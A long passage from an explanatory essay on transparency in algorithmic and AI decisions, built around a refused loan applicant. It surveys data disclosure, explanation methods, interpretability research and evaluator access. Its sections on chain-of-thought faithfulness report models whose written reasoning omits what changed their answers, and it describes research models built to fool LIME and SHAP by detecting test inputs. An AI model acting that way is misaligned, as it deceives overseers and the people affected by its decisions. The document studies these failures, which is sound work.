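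Competition is a better reason for secrecy, at least for some details. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) reports that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, as competition in the industry grew. Finding a good mix of data is expensive, and a rival that learned the mix could save much of the cost. The Commission accepted this argument when it left the exact mix out of the form. The argument is weak for public datasets, which any rival can download, but stronger for lists of crawled domains, which could reveal the sites a developer found most valuable. It doesn't justify withholding any of this information from regulators. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection, explains that EU law binds their staff to professional secrecy.

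Publishing training data would spread any personal information they contain, so privacy is a good reason not to release them. It is a weak reason not to name the websites they came from, except perhaps personal sites that carry their owner's name. Secrecy also makes some privacy claims impossible to check. For example, OpenAI states that it filters its data to reduce personal information, but outsiders can't find out how well the filter works without some access to the data.

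Nobody can review more than 10 trillion tokens by hand, but a crawler needs an address to fetch a page, so a developer that keeps the addresses can have a computer count the domains. This is harder if the developer has merged identical passages from different sites or discarded the addresses. The Commission makes some allowance for such problems by accepting the domain list as a downloadable file, asking less of small companies, and letting providers of older models declare and justify gaps. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have produced good summaries, and much richer companies could probably do the same. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article that Tech Policy Press published in March 2026, suggested that the large companies were taking advantage of the year in which the obligation applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

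Orr doubts that longer lists would improve accountability much, because a list of a dataset's contents does not explain why the developer chose them. For example, outsiders don't know how the big companies' crawlers decide which pages to fetch first, and research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. This is a reason to ask for more than lists, but lists are still useful, since a full list of domains would be one way to detect such a bias.

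### The error in Maya's file

None of this would help Maya. Her bank's formula is not a general-purpose model or generative AI, so neither law requires a summary of the loan records used to build it. Even perfect knowledge of those records would not show what went wrong in her case.

Her recorded debt of 9 includes a loan of 4 that she has already repaid. She really owes 5, and with that figure the formula gives

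score = 40 + 32 − 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 65

The mistake lowered her score by eight points. Without it, she would have been five points above the threshold instead of three below, and the bank would have approved her.

Suppose the bank only sends her a letter saying it refused her because of her existing debt. The letter accurately describes how the formula treated her, and she does have some debt, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the bank also publishes the formula and the threshold, Maya can enter her own figures, get 65 and see that her application should have passed. But she still can't tell what went wrong. Even if the bank tells her that she scored 57, it could have recorded her income as 24 instead of 32, or recorded an income of 28 and a debt of 7. Either mistake would produce 57. The bank might also have used a different version of the formula.

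She can tell that the error is in her debt figure only if she learns what value the bank recorded. The bank could disclose this value indirectly, for instance by telling her that debt took 18 points off her score. Since the formula subtracts two points for each thousand euros of debt, she could work out that the bank had recorded 9,000 euros.

Other people are unlikely to catch the mistake in Maya's file. A debt of 9 looks ordinary to a loan officer. An auditor who runs the formula on the file will get 57 and correctly conclude that the bank applied its formula as intended. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the file with the records of the lender Maya repaid, but Maya only has to remember that she repaid the debt.

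With a breakdown by loan, she would know which receipt to look for. If she also knew where the figure came from, she could tell whether the bank made the mistake or copied it from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records and supplies them to lenders. If the bureau made the mistake and only the bank corrects it, the next lender may receive the same wrong figure. In the EU, she can use her legal right of access to ask the bank for the data it holds about her.

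### How common such errors are

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured errors in credit files in a study reported to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports from the three national credit bureaus and dispute anything that looked wrong. About 26% found at least one potentially material error. After the disputes, 21% had at least one report changed by a bureau, and 13% saw a credit score change as a result. About 5% had a score change large enough that they might have qualified for a cheaper loan.

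These figures may be too low or too high. Participants could dispute only the errors they noticed, so the study may have missed some. A bureau may also delete an entry because the lender never replied to its enquiry, so a change does not prove that the entry was wrong. The study is also old and covers only the United States, where the bureaus and the rules differ from those in Europe. Still, it suggests that mistakes in credit files are common and that most of them do not affect the terms a person is offered.

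Whether a mistake matters depends partly on how close someone is to a threshold. If an applicant with an income of 60 had the same error on file and otherwise matched Maya, the bank would give that person 85 points instead of 93 and still approve the loan. The applicant would have little reason to ask for the file, and the repaid loan could stay on it until a later decision was close enough for the error to matter.

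## What can be known about the system

Maya's file shows what the bank fed into its model. To find out what the model did with those figures, people can read documents about it, read the model itself, test how its output changes when the input changes, or examine its internal calculations. Reading the model is enough if it is a short formula, but each of these methods gives only a partial account of a neural network.

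### What developers document

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document in which developers state what a model is for, how they tested it and how well it performed, with separate results for different groups of people. A card for the bank's formula might report that 8% of past borrowers who repaid would have scored below 60, but 15% of those who had recently moved house. Maya could learn from this that the formula is more likely to underrate people who have just moved, but not why she scored 57.

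Developers of large language models publish system cards, which are longer and also cover safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. They write these cards themselves and choose which tests to report, so it matters how much outsiders can check.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many uses. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

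| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

The drop in the average since 2024 overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. It also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 and no longer does, and only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

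Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, a score of zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Most companies publish test results, but often in too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has trained on the questions can do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The scores are for models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

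EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, objected that the first edition of the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. GPT-4 scored 48 although OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built the model. Releasing a model's parameters and training data earned only 3 points. The group also warned that companies would write documents to collect points. Its members were not neutral, since some had worked on a model they thought the index had scored too low.

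The 2025 edition partly addresses the warning about empty documents by asking for more useful disclosures, but it still gives only a few points for releasing parameters, code and data. That is defensible for business customers but serves researchers poorly, since they can use the parameters to run tests that the developer never thought of. Giving more points for these releases wouldn't help Maya much either, because a company could score 100 without anyone being able to tell her why its model led a bank to refuse her.

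### Models that people can read

Anyone who has the bank's formula can recalculate Maya's score, work out any other applicant's score and object to the formula itself, for instance because it penalises people for moving.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions. A simple explanation of a complex model cannot match it everywhere, she argues, because if it did, the organisation could discard the model and use the explanation instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who receive it can't tell which. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%.

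Rudin's other main claim is that organisations rarely gain much accuracy from complex models when their data consist of meaningful features, such as income and debt. She cites COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. She sees reason to expect this elsewhere because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

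The argument about false explanations is stronger for a regulator than for Maya. A regulator wants to know how the model treats everyone, and a summary that fails for one applicant in ten may leave out exactly the people who need protection. Maya wants a true statement about one decision, such as "You would have been approved with 1,500 euros less debt", which can be accurate even if nobody can summarise the rest of the model.

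The evidence on whether complex methods are more accurate than readable ones is mixed. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), by Stefan Lessmann and colleagues, compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods predicted default better than logistic regression, the readable method that lenders traditionally use. The differences were mostly modest, but even a modest improvement can save a lender with a million customers a lot of money. However, some readable methods are better than logistic regression. A newer kind of additive model replaces each of its multipliers with a curve, so that debt can start to count heavily only above a certain level, and a person can still read each curve from a chart.

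A bank can train both kinds of model on its own loan records and compare them, even if the general dispute remains unsettled. This takes little computation for a table of loans. If the bank then chooses the opaque model, it can state how many defaults it expects to avoid in return for being less able to explain its refusals.

### How post hoc explanations work

If the bank chooses an opaque model, an analyst who can run it can still compute post hoc explanations by feeding in altered applications and recording the results. Four common methods produce different kinds of explanation, and Maya's formula is simple enough to show how each works.

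A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to find one in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A computer searches for an altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model's score and the target is 60. The first part is large when the altered application's score is far from the target, and the second is large when the altered application differs a lot from the real one. λ sets the weight given to reaching the target.

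Maya is three points short, so her counterfactuals need no computer. The bank would have approved her with any one of these changes:

- an income of 35 instead of 32: 40 + 35 − 18 + 3 = 60
- a debt of 7.5 instead of 9: 40 + 32 − 15 + 3 = 60
- two years at her address instead of one: 40 + 32 − 18 + 6 = 60

Combinations also work, such as 1 more in income and 1 less in debt. Which change is smallest depends on how the analyst measures distance. In the formula's units, one year is a smaller change than 1.5 or 3 thousand euros. But the analyst might divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that feature, say 15 for income, 5 for debt and 3 for years. The changes are then 0.2 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.33 for years, so the income change is the smallest. All of these statements start from the recorded debt of 9, which is wrong.

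LIME fits a simple model around a single decision. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). In a basic version for loans, the software generates thousands of random variations on Maya's application and runs the bank's model on each. It gives more weight to variations that resemble her real application, then finds the weighted sum of features that best reproduces the model's scores. If the bank's model is the formula, LIME will recover its multipliers of 1, −2 and 3. If the model is a neural network that penalises debt only above 8, LIME will produce a steep penalty if the analyst chooses a range of debts close to 9 and a gentler one if the analyst chooses a wider range.

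Shapley values assign each of Maya's features a share of the difference between her score and an average score. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised it for machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 6 and four years at their address, which gives a score of 70. The analyst replaces these figures with Maya's one at a time. Her income adds 2 points, her debt subtracts 6 and her single year at the address subtracts 9. These changes add up to the 13-point drop from 70 to Maya's score of 57.

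The order of the replacements doesn't affect the result in this formula, but it would if the bank also deducted 10 points from anyone who had a debt above 8 and had spent less than two years at their address. Whichever of these two features the analyst replaced last would then seem to account for Maya's whole 10-point deduction. The Shapley method averages the results over every possible order, so each of the two features gets 5 points. With 20 features there are about a million combinations to run, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

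The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal. Another group of applicants might average an income of 30, a debt of 3 and two years at their address, which also gives a score of 70. Compared with them, Maya loses 12 points for debt and only 3 for her time at the address. Both calculations are correct, so the bank could give either her debt or her recent move as the main reason.

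An anchor is a rule that almost always determines the model's decision, whatever the other features are. In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published a method for finding anchors. The software starts with an empty rule and tries adding conditions from Maya's application, such as "debt of 9 or more". For each candidate rule, it samples applicants who meet the conditions and checks how often the model refuses them. It keeps the most promising rules and adds conditions until the model refuses, say, 95% of the sample. Of the rules that reach this level, it selects the one that covers the most people.

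For Maya, the rule might be a debt of 9 or more and at most one year at the current address. Someone who meets both conditions scores at most 25 plus their income, so the bank refuses everyone in this group who earns less than 35. If they make up at least 95% of the group, the rule is an anchor. Maya can learn from it that her debt and recent move together were nearly enough to rule her out, but not that she was only three points short of approval.

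### Unstable and manipulated explanations

These methods can give unreliable results even when everyone acts in good faith. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) that tiny changes to an input could greatly alter the explanations from LIME and SHAP while barely changing the model's output. Two applicants with almost identical files might therefore get different reasons for the same refusal. LIME also relies on random variations of the input, so two runs on the same file can rank the features differently, although larger samples reduce this problem.

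Different explanation methods can also give conflicting results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often differed on which features mattered most, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way of choosing between them. Some disagreement is harmless, since the methods address different questions. But an applicant who gets a single list of "main reasons" does not know that another method might have produced a different list.

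A dishonest organisation can even build a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods run the model on artificial applicants, many of them implausible, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years at one address. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such cases. Their model used race or gender to decide about real people, but used a harmless feature when the detector flagged an applicant as artificial. The explanations mostly attributed the decisions to the harmless feature. In a later paper, some of the same researchers trained models whose counterfactuals seemed equally demanding for different groups, but slightly altering the inputs revealed much easier routes to approval for one group.

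The experiments show that such deception is possible, but not that lenders practise it. They also suggest that an inspector can guard against it by comparing the model's decisions on pairs of realistic applications that are identical except for gender, since the detector would have much more difficulty distinguishing these from real ones. Counterfactuals are the easiest of these explanations to verify, because the inspector only has to enter the changed figures and see whether the model approves the application. Maya can do the same only if the bank lets her run the model.

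### What a language model's written reasoning reveals

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications could have it write out its reasoning before deciding. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what influenced the decision. The text can itself influence the decision, since a language model produces each word based on the words before it, but it can also leave out other influences.

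In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers concluded that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

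In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. Another was a claim that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that Young could assess. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. Of the six kinds of hint, models acknowledged the claim about their own earlier answer least often, at 35.5%.

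These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also had two automated systems judge the same responses. For the professor's hint, one found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the other in 97.3%. A single faithfulness score for a model therefore means little unless the reader knows exactly which test produced it. In every version of the test, however, the written reasoning for some answers omits something that changed them.

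Many models write a long passage of reasoning followed by a short answer for the user. A bank that deletes the reasoning and shows customers only the answer may be deleting the only mention of what decided the case. A rough keyword count in Young's data found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

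Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 advanced models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, it usually answered no again, this time with the explanation that the comparison made no sense across continents.

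The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the answers to the two often contradicted each other and fitted a wider lean towards yes or no. By this test, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers acknowledge that a change of wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts. But they found signs of the lean in the models' internal calculations before the reasoning began, which supports their interpretation.

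*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to Maya's situation. It had seven language models act as loan officers and used up to 2,500 synthetic applications to produce pairs meant to differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It looked for factors that shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

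They found such factors in all seven models, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five models favoured women. Two approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

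The applications were synthetic, and the variations were written by another AI model that may have changed more than the researchers intended. The researchers don't claim that every factor they found is unfair. Still, an applicant who read either account of the debt ratio would find a sensible financial reason but would not learn that a sentence about religion could have reversed the decision.

All of these models are now old, but newer ones are not clearly easier to check. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability can leave more of its reasoning out of what it writes. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

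### What researchers can learn from a model's internals

A neural network computes numbers called activations as it turns an input into an output. Researchers can read these to find out what information a model has represented, even if that information never appears in its output. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that translates the activations at a given layer into the concepts they represent.

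Such readings can reveal influences on a model before it writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* reports, in a review of earlier work, that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple detectors on activations from before the written reasoning began. The detectors predicted whether a model would use a planted hint, and they were as accurate as another language model that had read all of the reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on readings from successive layers that detects unfaithful reasoning and helps locate where it goes wrong.

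But a model can represent a fact without using it. The activations might show that a bank's model had represented Maya's gender, which would be unsurprising if her first name was on the form. To find out whether her gender affected the output, researchers have to change the activations that represent it and see whether the output changes.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cause of its wrong answers. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They traced much of the effect to one internal feature associated with refusing requests, which steered the model's attention away from the correct option. When they suppressed that feature, accuracy rose to 93%. They present the work as preliminary,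 and it concerns a small model and a very simple task, but suppressing the feature gives far more convincing evidence of a cause than observing it alone could.

Nobody can yet do this routinely for whatever decision a bank might want explained. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three tools for reading activations help explain behaviour that nobody had planted. They first collected surprising behaviour from several language models and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

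They then gave another AI model the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output described that part of the prompt as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

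The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. A planted quirk tends to show up in the activations as an out-of-place concept. But the cause of an ordinary decision is usually something already in the prompt, so finding that concept in the activations doesn't help much. The negative result applies only to tools that read activations, because the researchers excluded tools that alter them. Even so, the result is a bad sign for cases that nobody can check by editing the prompt, where such tools would be most valuable.

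Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the predictions improved considerably. But each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either had special access to the causes of its own answers.

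Leading research teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now concentrates on problems such as detecting misbehaviour and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. As of late 2026, researchers can often detect that a model has represented something, and with enough work they can sometimes prove that the representation affected a particular kind of answer. They cannot fully explain why a leading language model made a given decision.

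### Explaining one decision about one person

Much of this evidence describes averages. If a model approves formally written applications 4 percentage points more often, tone makes no difference to most applicants, and the average can't show whether it makes a difference to Maya. Someone has to test her application to find out.

Suppose the bank's language model refused her after reading a chatty letter. An auditor could run the same application 100 times, then another 100 times with the letter rewritten in a formal style. The auditor could also use the model's written reasoning and activations to decide what else to vary. Such tests can be inexpensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about one or two dollars on each of their investigations, which involved 5 to 15 such experiments. But the auditor could run the test only if the bank or the provider had kept the exact application, instructions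 and model version that the bank used.

If the model approved the original letter in 20 of 100 runs and the formal one in 60, the auditor could conclude that Maya's tone greatly reduced her chances. But her tone may not have decided the case, because the model refused the formal letter in 40 runs and so might have refused her even if she had written formally. The bank could set the model to give the same answer every time, but a trivial change of wording might still flip the decision, so the auditor would have to try many wordings to tell a real influence from an accident. With the short formula, the auditor has nothing to estimate. One more year at her address would have raised Maya's score to exactly 60, and the bank would have approved her.

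## What can be known about the process

The bank refused Maya because her score of 57 was below the software's threshold of 60. The bank's credit committee had approved 55, but an employee typed 60 into the software by mistake. Maya should have passed, even with the wrong debt on file.

No explanation of the model would reveal that the threshold is wrong. "With an income of 35, you would have passed" accurately describes how the software ran, and an engineer who read every line of it would correctly report that it refuses anyone below 60. Nothing in the formula shows that 60 is wrong, since any number could serve as a threshold. To find the error, someone has to compare the threshold in the software with the one the committee approved.

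A change log, which records each alteration to a system, would make it easy to check a change against the decision behind it. Suppose an entry for 3 March shows that an employee raised the threshold from 58 to 60 and cited the committee's decision of 24 February, but the minutes of that meeting record a threshold of 55. If the employee had cited no decision, the entry would look like an ordinary change of policy. Maya could see the problem without the log if the bank published the approved threshold of 55 and told her that she scored 57.

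The bank refused her only because two mistakes coincided. With the correct debt figure, she would have scored 65 and passed even with the cutoff at 60. If the bank corrects only her debt figure, she will get her loan, but the bank will keep wrongly refusing everyone else who scores from 55 up to 60.

Errors in real scoring systems can also come from outside the model and the person's file. For about three weeks in spring 2022, a coding error led the US credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong scores. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. It also said that the error had not changed their credit reports, so people could not have detected it by checking them.

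### Goals, tests and responsibilities

PyKale's *Process transparency* sorts process information by phase, either design and development or deployment, and by four levels. Substantive information covers the content of the work, such as test results. Procedural information covers how people did the work, and governance information covers who oversaw it and who is liable. The fourth level covers whether the work complied with norms and standards. The figure of 60 is accurate substantive information about the bank's software, and it looks wrong only to someone who also asks who had the authority to set it and what they decided.

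Choosing what a system should predict comes earlier and can do more damage. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a system that picked US patients for extra care. Its developer had trained it to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they would be. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. By the paper's estimate, removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. The system predicted costs well, so a test of its accuracy would have found little wrong, even though the decision to predict costs was at fault.

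Maya's formula predicts default. People at the software company or the bank decided what counts as a default, which past borrowers to test the formula on, and how many errors to accept. ICO's *The principles to follow* asks organisations to settle who is accountable at each stage, from defining the outcome to explaining the decision, and to make the whole process traceable. It also asks for a "designated and capable" person whom people can contact to query or contest a decision. That person could tell Maya about the threshold only if someone had kept the records.

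### What logs and impact assessments record

Several instruments preserve facts of this kind, and they differ in what they would reveal about the bank's mistake.

| Instrument | What it records | Who can usually read it | Would it expose the wrong threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | The time, inputs and output of each decision | Provider, bank, regulator | Only if it includes the threshold and the reader knows the policy |
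| Change log | Each new setting or version, with who made the change and why | Provider or bank, sometimes an auditor | Yes, when read beside the committee's minutes |
| Impact assessment | The purpose, the people affected, the risks and the planned safeguards | Bank and regulator; some governments publish theirs | Possibly, if it states the approved threshold |
| Public register | Which tools public bodies use, and what for | Anyone | No, since it describes a tool in general and omits private banks |
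| Outside evaluation | What an independent examiner found | The examiner; the public reads what the examiner may publish | Yes, if the examiner sees both the log and the minutes |

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks keep them with the records that financial law requires. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, they would apply to uses such as credit scoring from December 2027 at the latest.

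The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. For a credit model, the Act states the purpose of the logs but not what they must contain. A log with Maya's three figures, her score and the time might therefore comply even if it omitted the threshold.

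Organisations carry out impact assessments before a system makes its first decision. Under the AI Act, a bank that scores people's creditworthiness has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and notify a regulator of the results, but it need not publish them. Data protection law requires a separate assessment of risky uses of personal data, also with no general duty to publish. Canada requires its federal departments to publish their assessments of automated decision systems.

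An assessment records how software is meant to work. It can't show what the software actually did, but if a bank's assessment gives 55 as the approved threshold, an inspector could notice that the software uses a different one.

### How complete public registers are

Government bodies use public registers to list their algorithmic tools. The UK's register is based on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a template for describing tools that public bodies use in decisions affecting the public. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records cover the data, the technology, risk management and the role of trained staff.

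The UK government has made these records compulsory for central departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which tools the rule covers and how to handle sensitive information. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every such tool that departments had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government kept this promise and had published 125 records by April 2026. A later unofficial count, in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, found 136 records from 73 bodies.

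The promise left out the departments' associated public bodies, any tool adopted after March 2025 and any tool a department had failed to identify. Without an independent count of the tools in use, nobody can work out what share the 136 records cover.

The Dutch register is much larger. It opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms and had 291 by February 2024, when Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reported that these were only a fraction of the risky algorithms in government use. By 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 participating organisations. Only 41 descriptions were of high-risk AI systems, 653 were of "impactful" algorithms, and more than half were in a residual category.

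About 195 of the 342 Dutch municipalities had published something by then. Roughly 90 had joined without publishing, and 58 had not joined. Only 2 of the 25 regional public health services had published anything. When a small municipality has no entries, a resident can't tell whether it has nothing to register or has neglected to register it.

Central government has also been slow. After members of parliament complained about progress, the ministries promised the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that they would register the high-risk systems they use by the end of 2025. One ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it planned to register at least one impactful algorithm by then and the rest a year later.

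Even a short entry in the Algorithm Register can be useful. One describes a decision tree that helps the Dutch health inspectorate choose which new care providers to examine first. The entry gives the tool's purpose, its status and the kind of impact assessment carried out. A care provider who reads it at least learns that the ranking exists and can ask about it.

Requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much about it. Australia has required its federal agencies to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little substance (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

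### When only the evaluator sees the evidence

An organisation that won't publish its records may still show them to an outsider. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the information about this process is secret, but according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, and interviews with staff.

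In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI doing research. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that rivals could use the details to speed up their own work.

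METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than Maya would know if the bank left the threshold out of its letter. They still can't check whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

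An earlier document shows how much a public version can omit from the private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but its readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models at the time were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

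Anthropic had set out its general reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this is enough. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for "verifying" and "auditing" to mean much. Evaluators of AI risk have to make judgement calls instead of applying settled rules as financial auditors do, and other researchers can't improve on those calls, or turn them into standards, unless they see the evidence.

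The dispute has since reached the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

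Anthropic's reason is a serious argument against publication. Disclosing the company's methods to rivals could not be undone, and faster progress by rivals might add to the risk METR was studying. The reason is weaker for refusing a committee that offers to keep the report confidential. A copy might leak, but Anthropic does not make that argument in its letter. The case also shows how much outside evaluation depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

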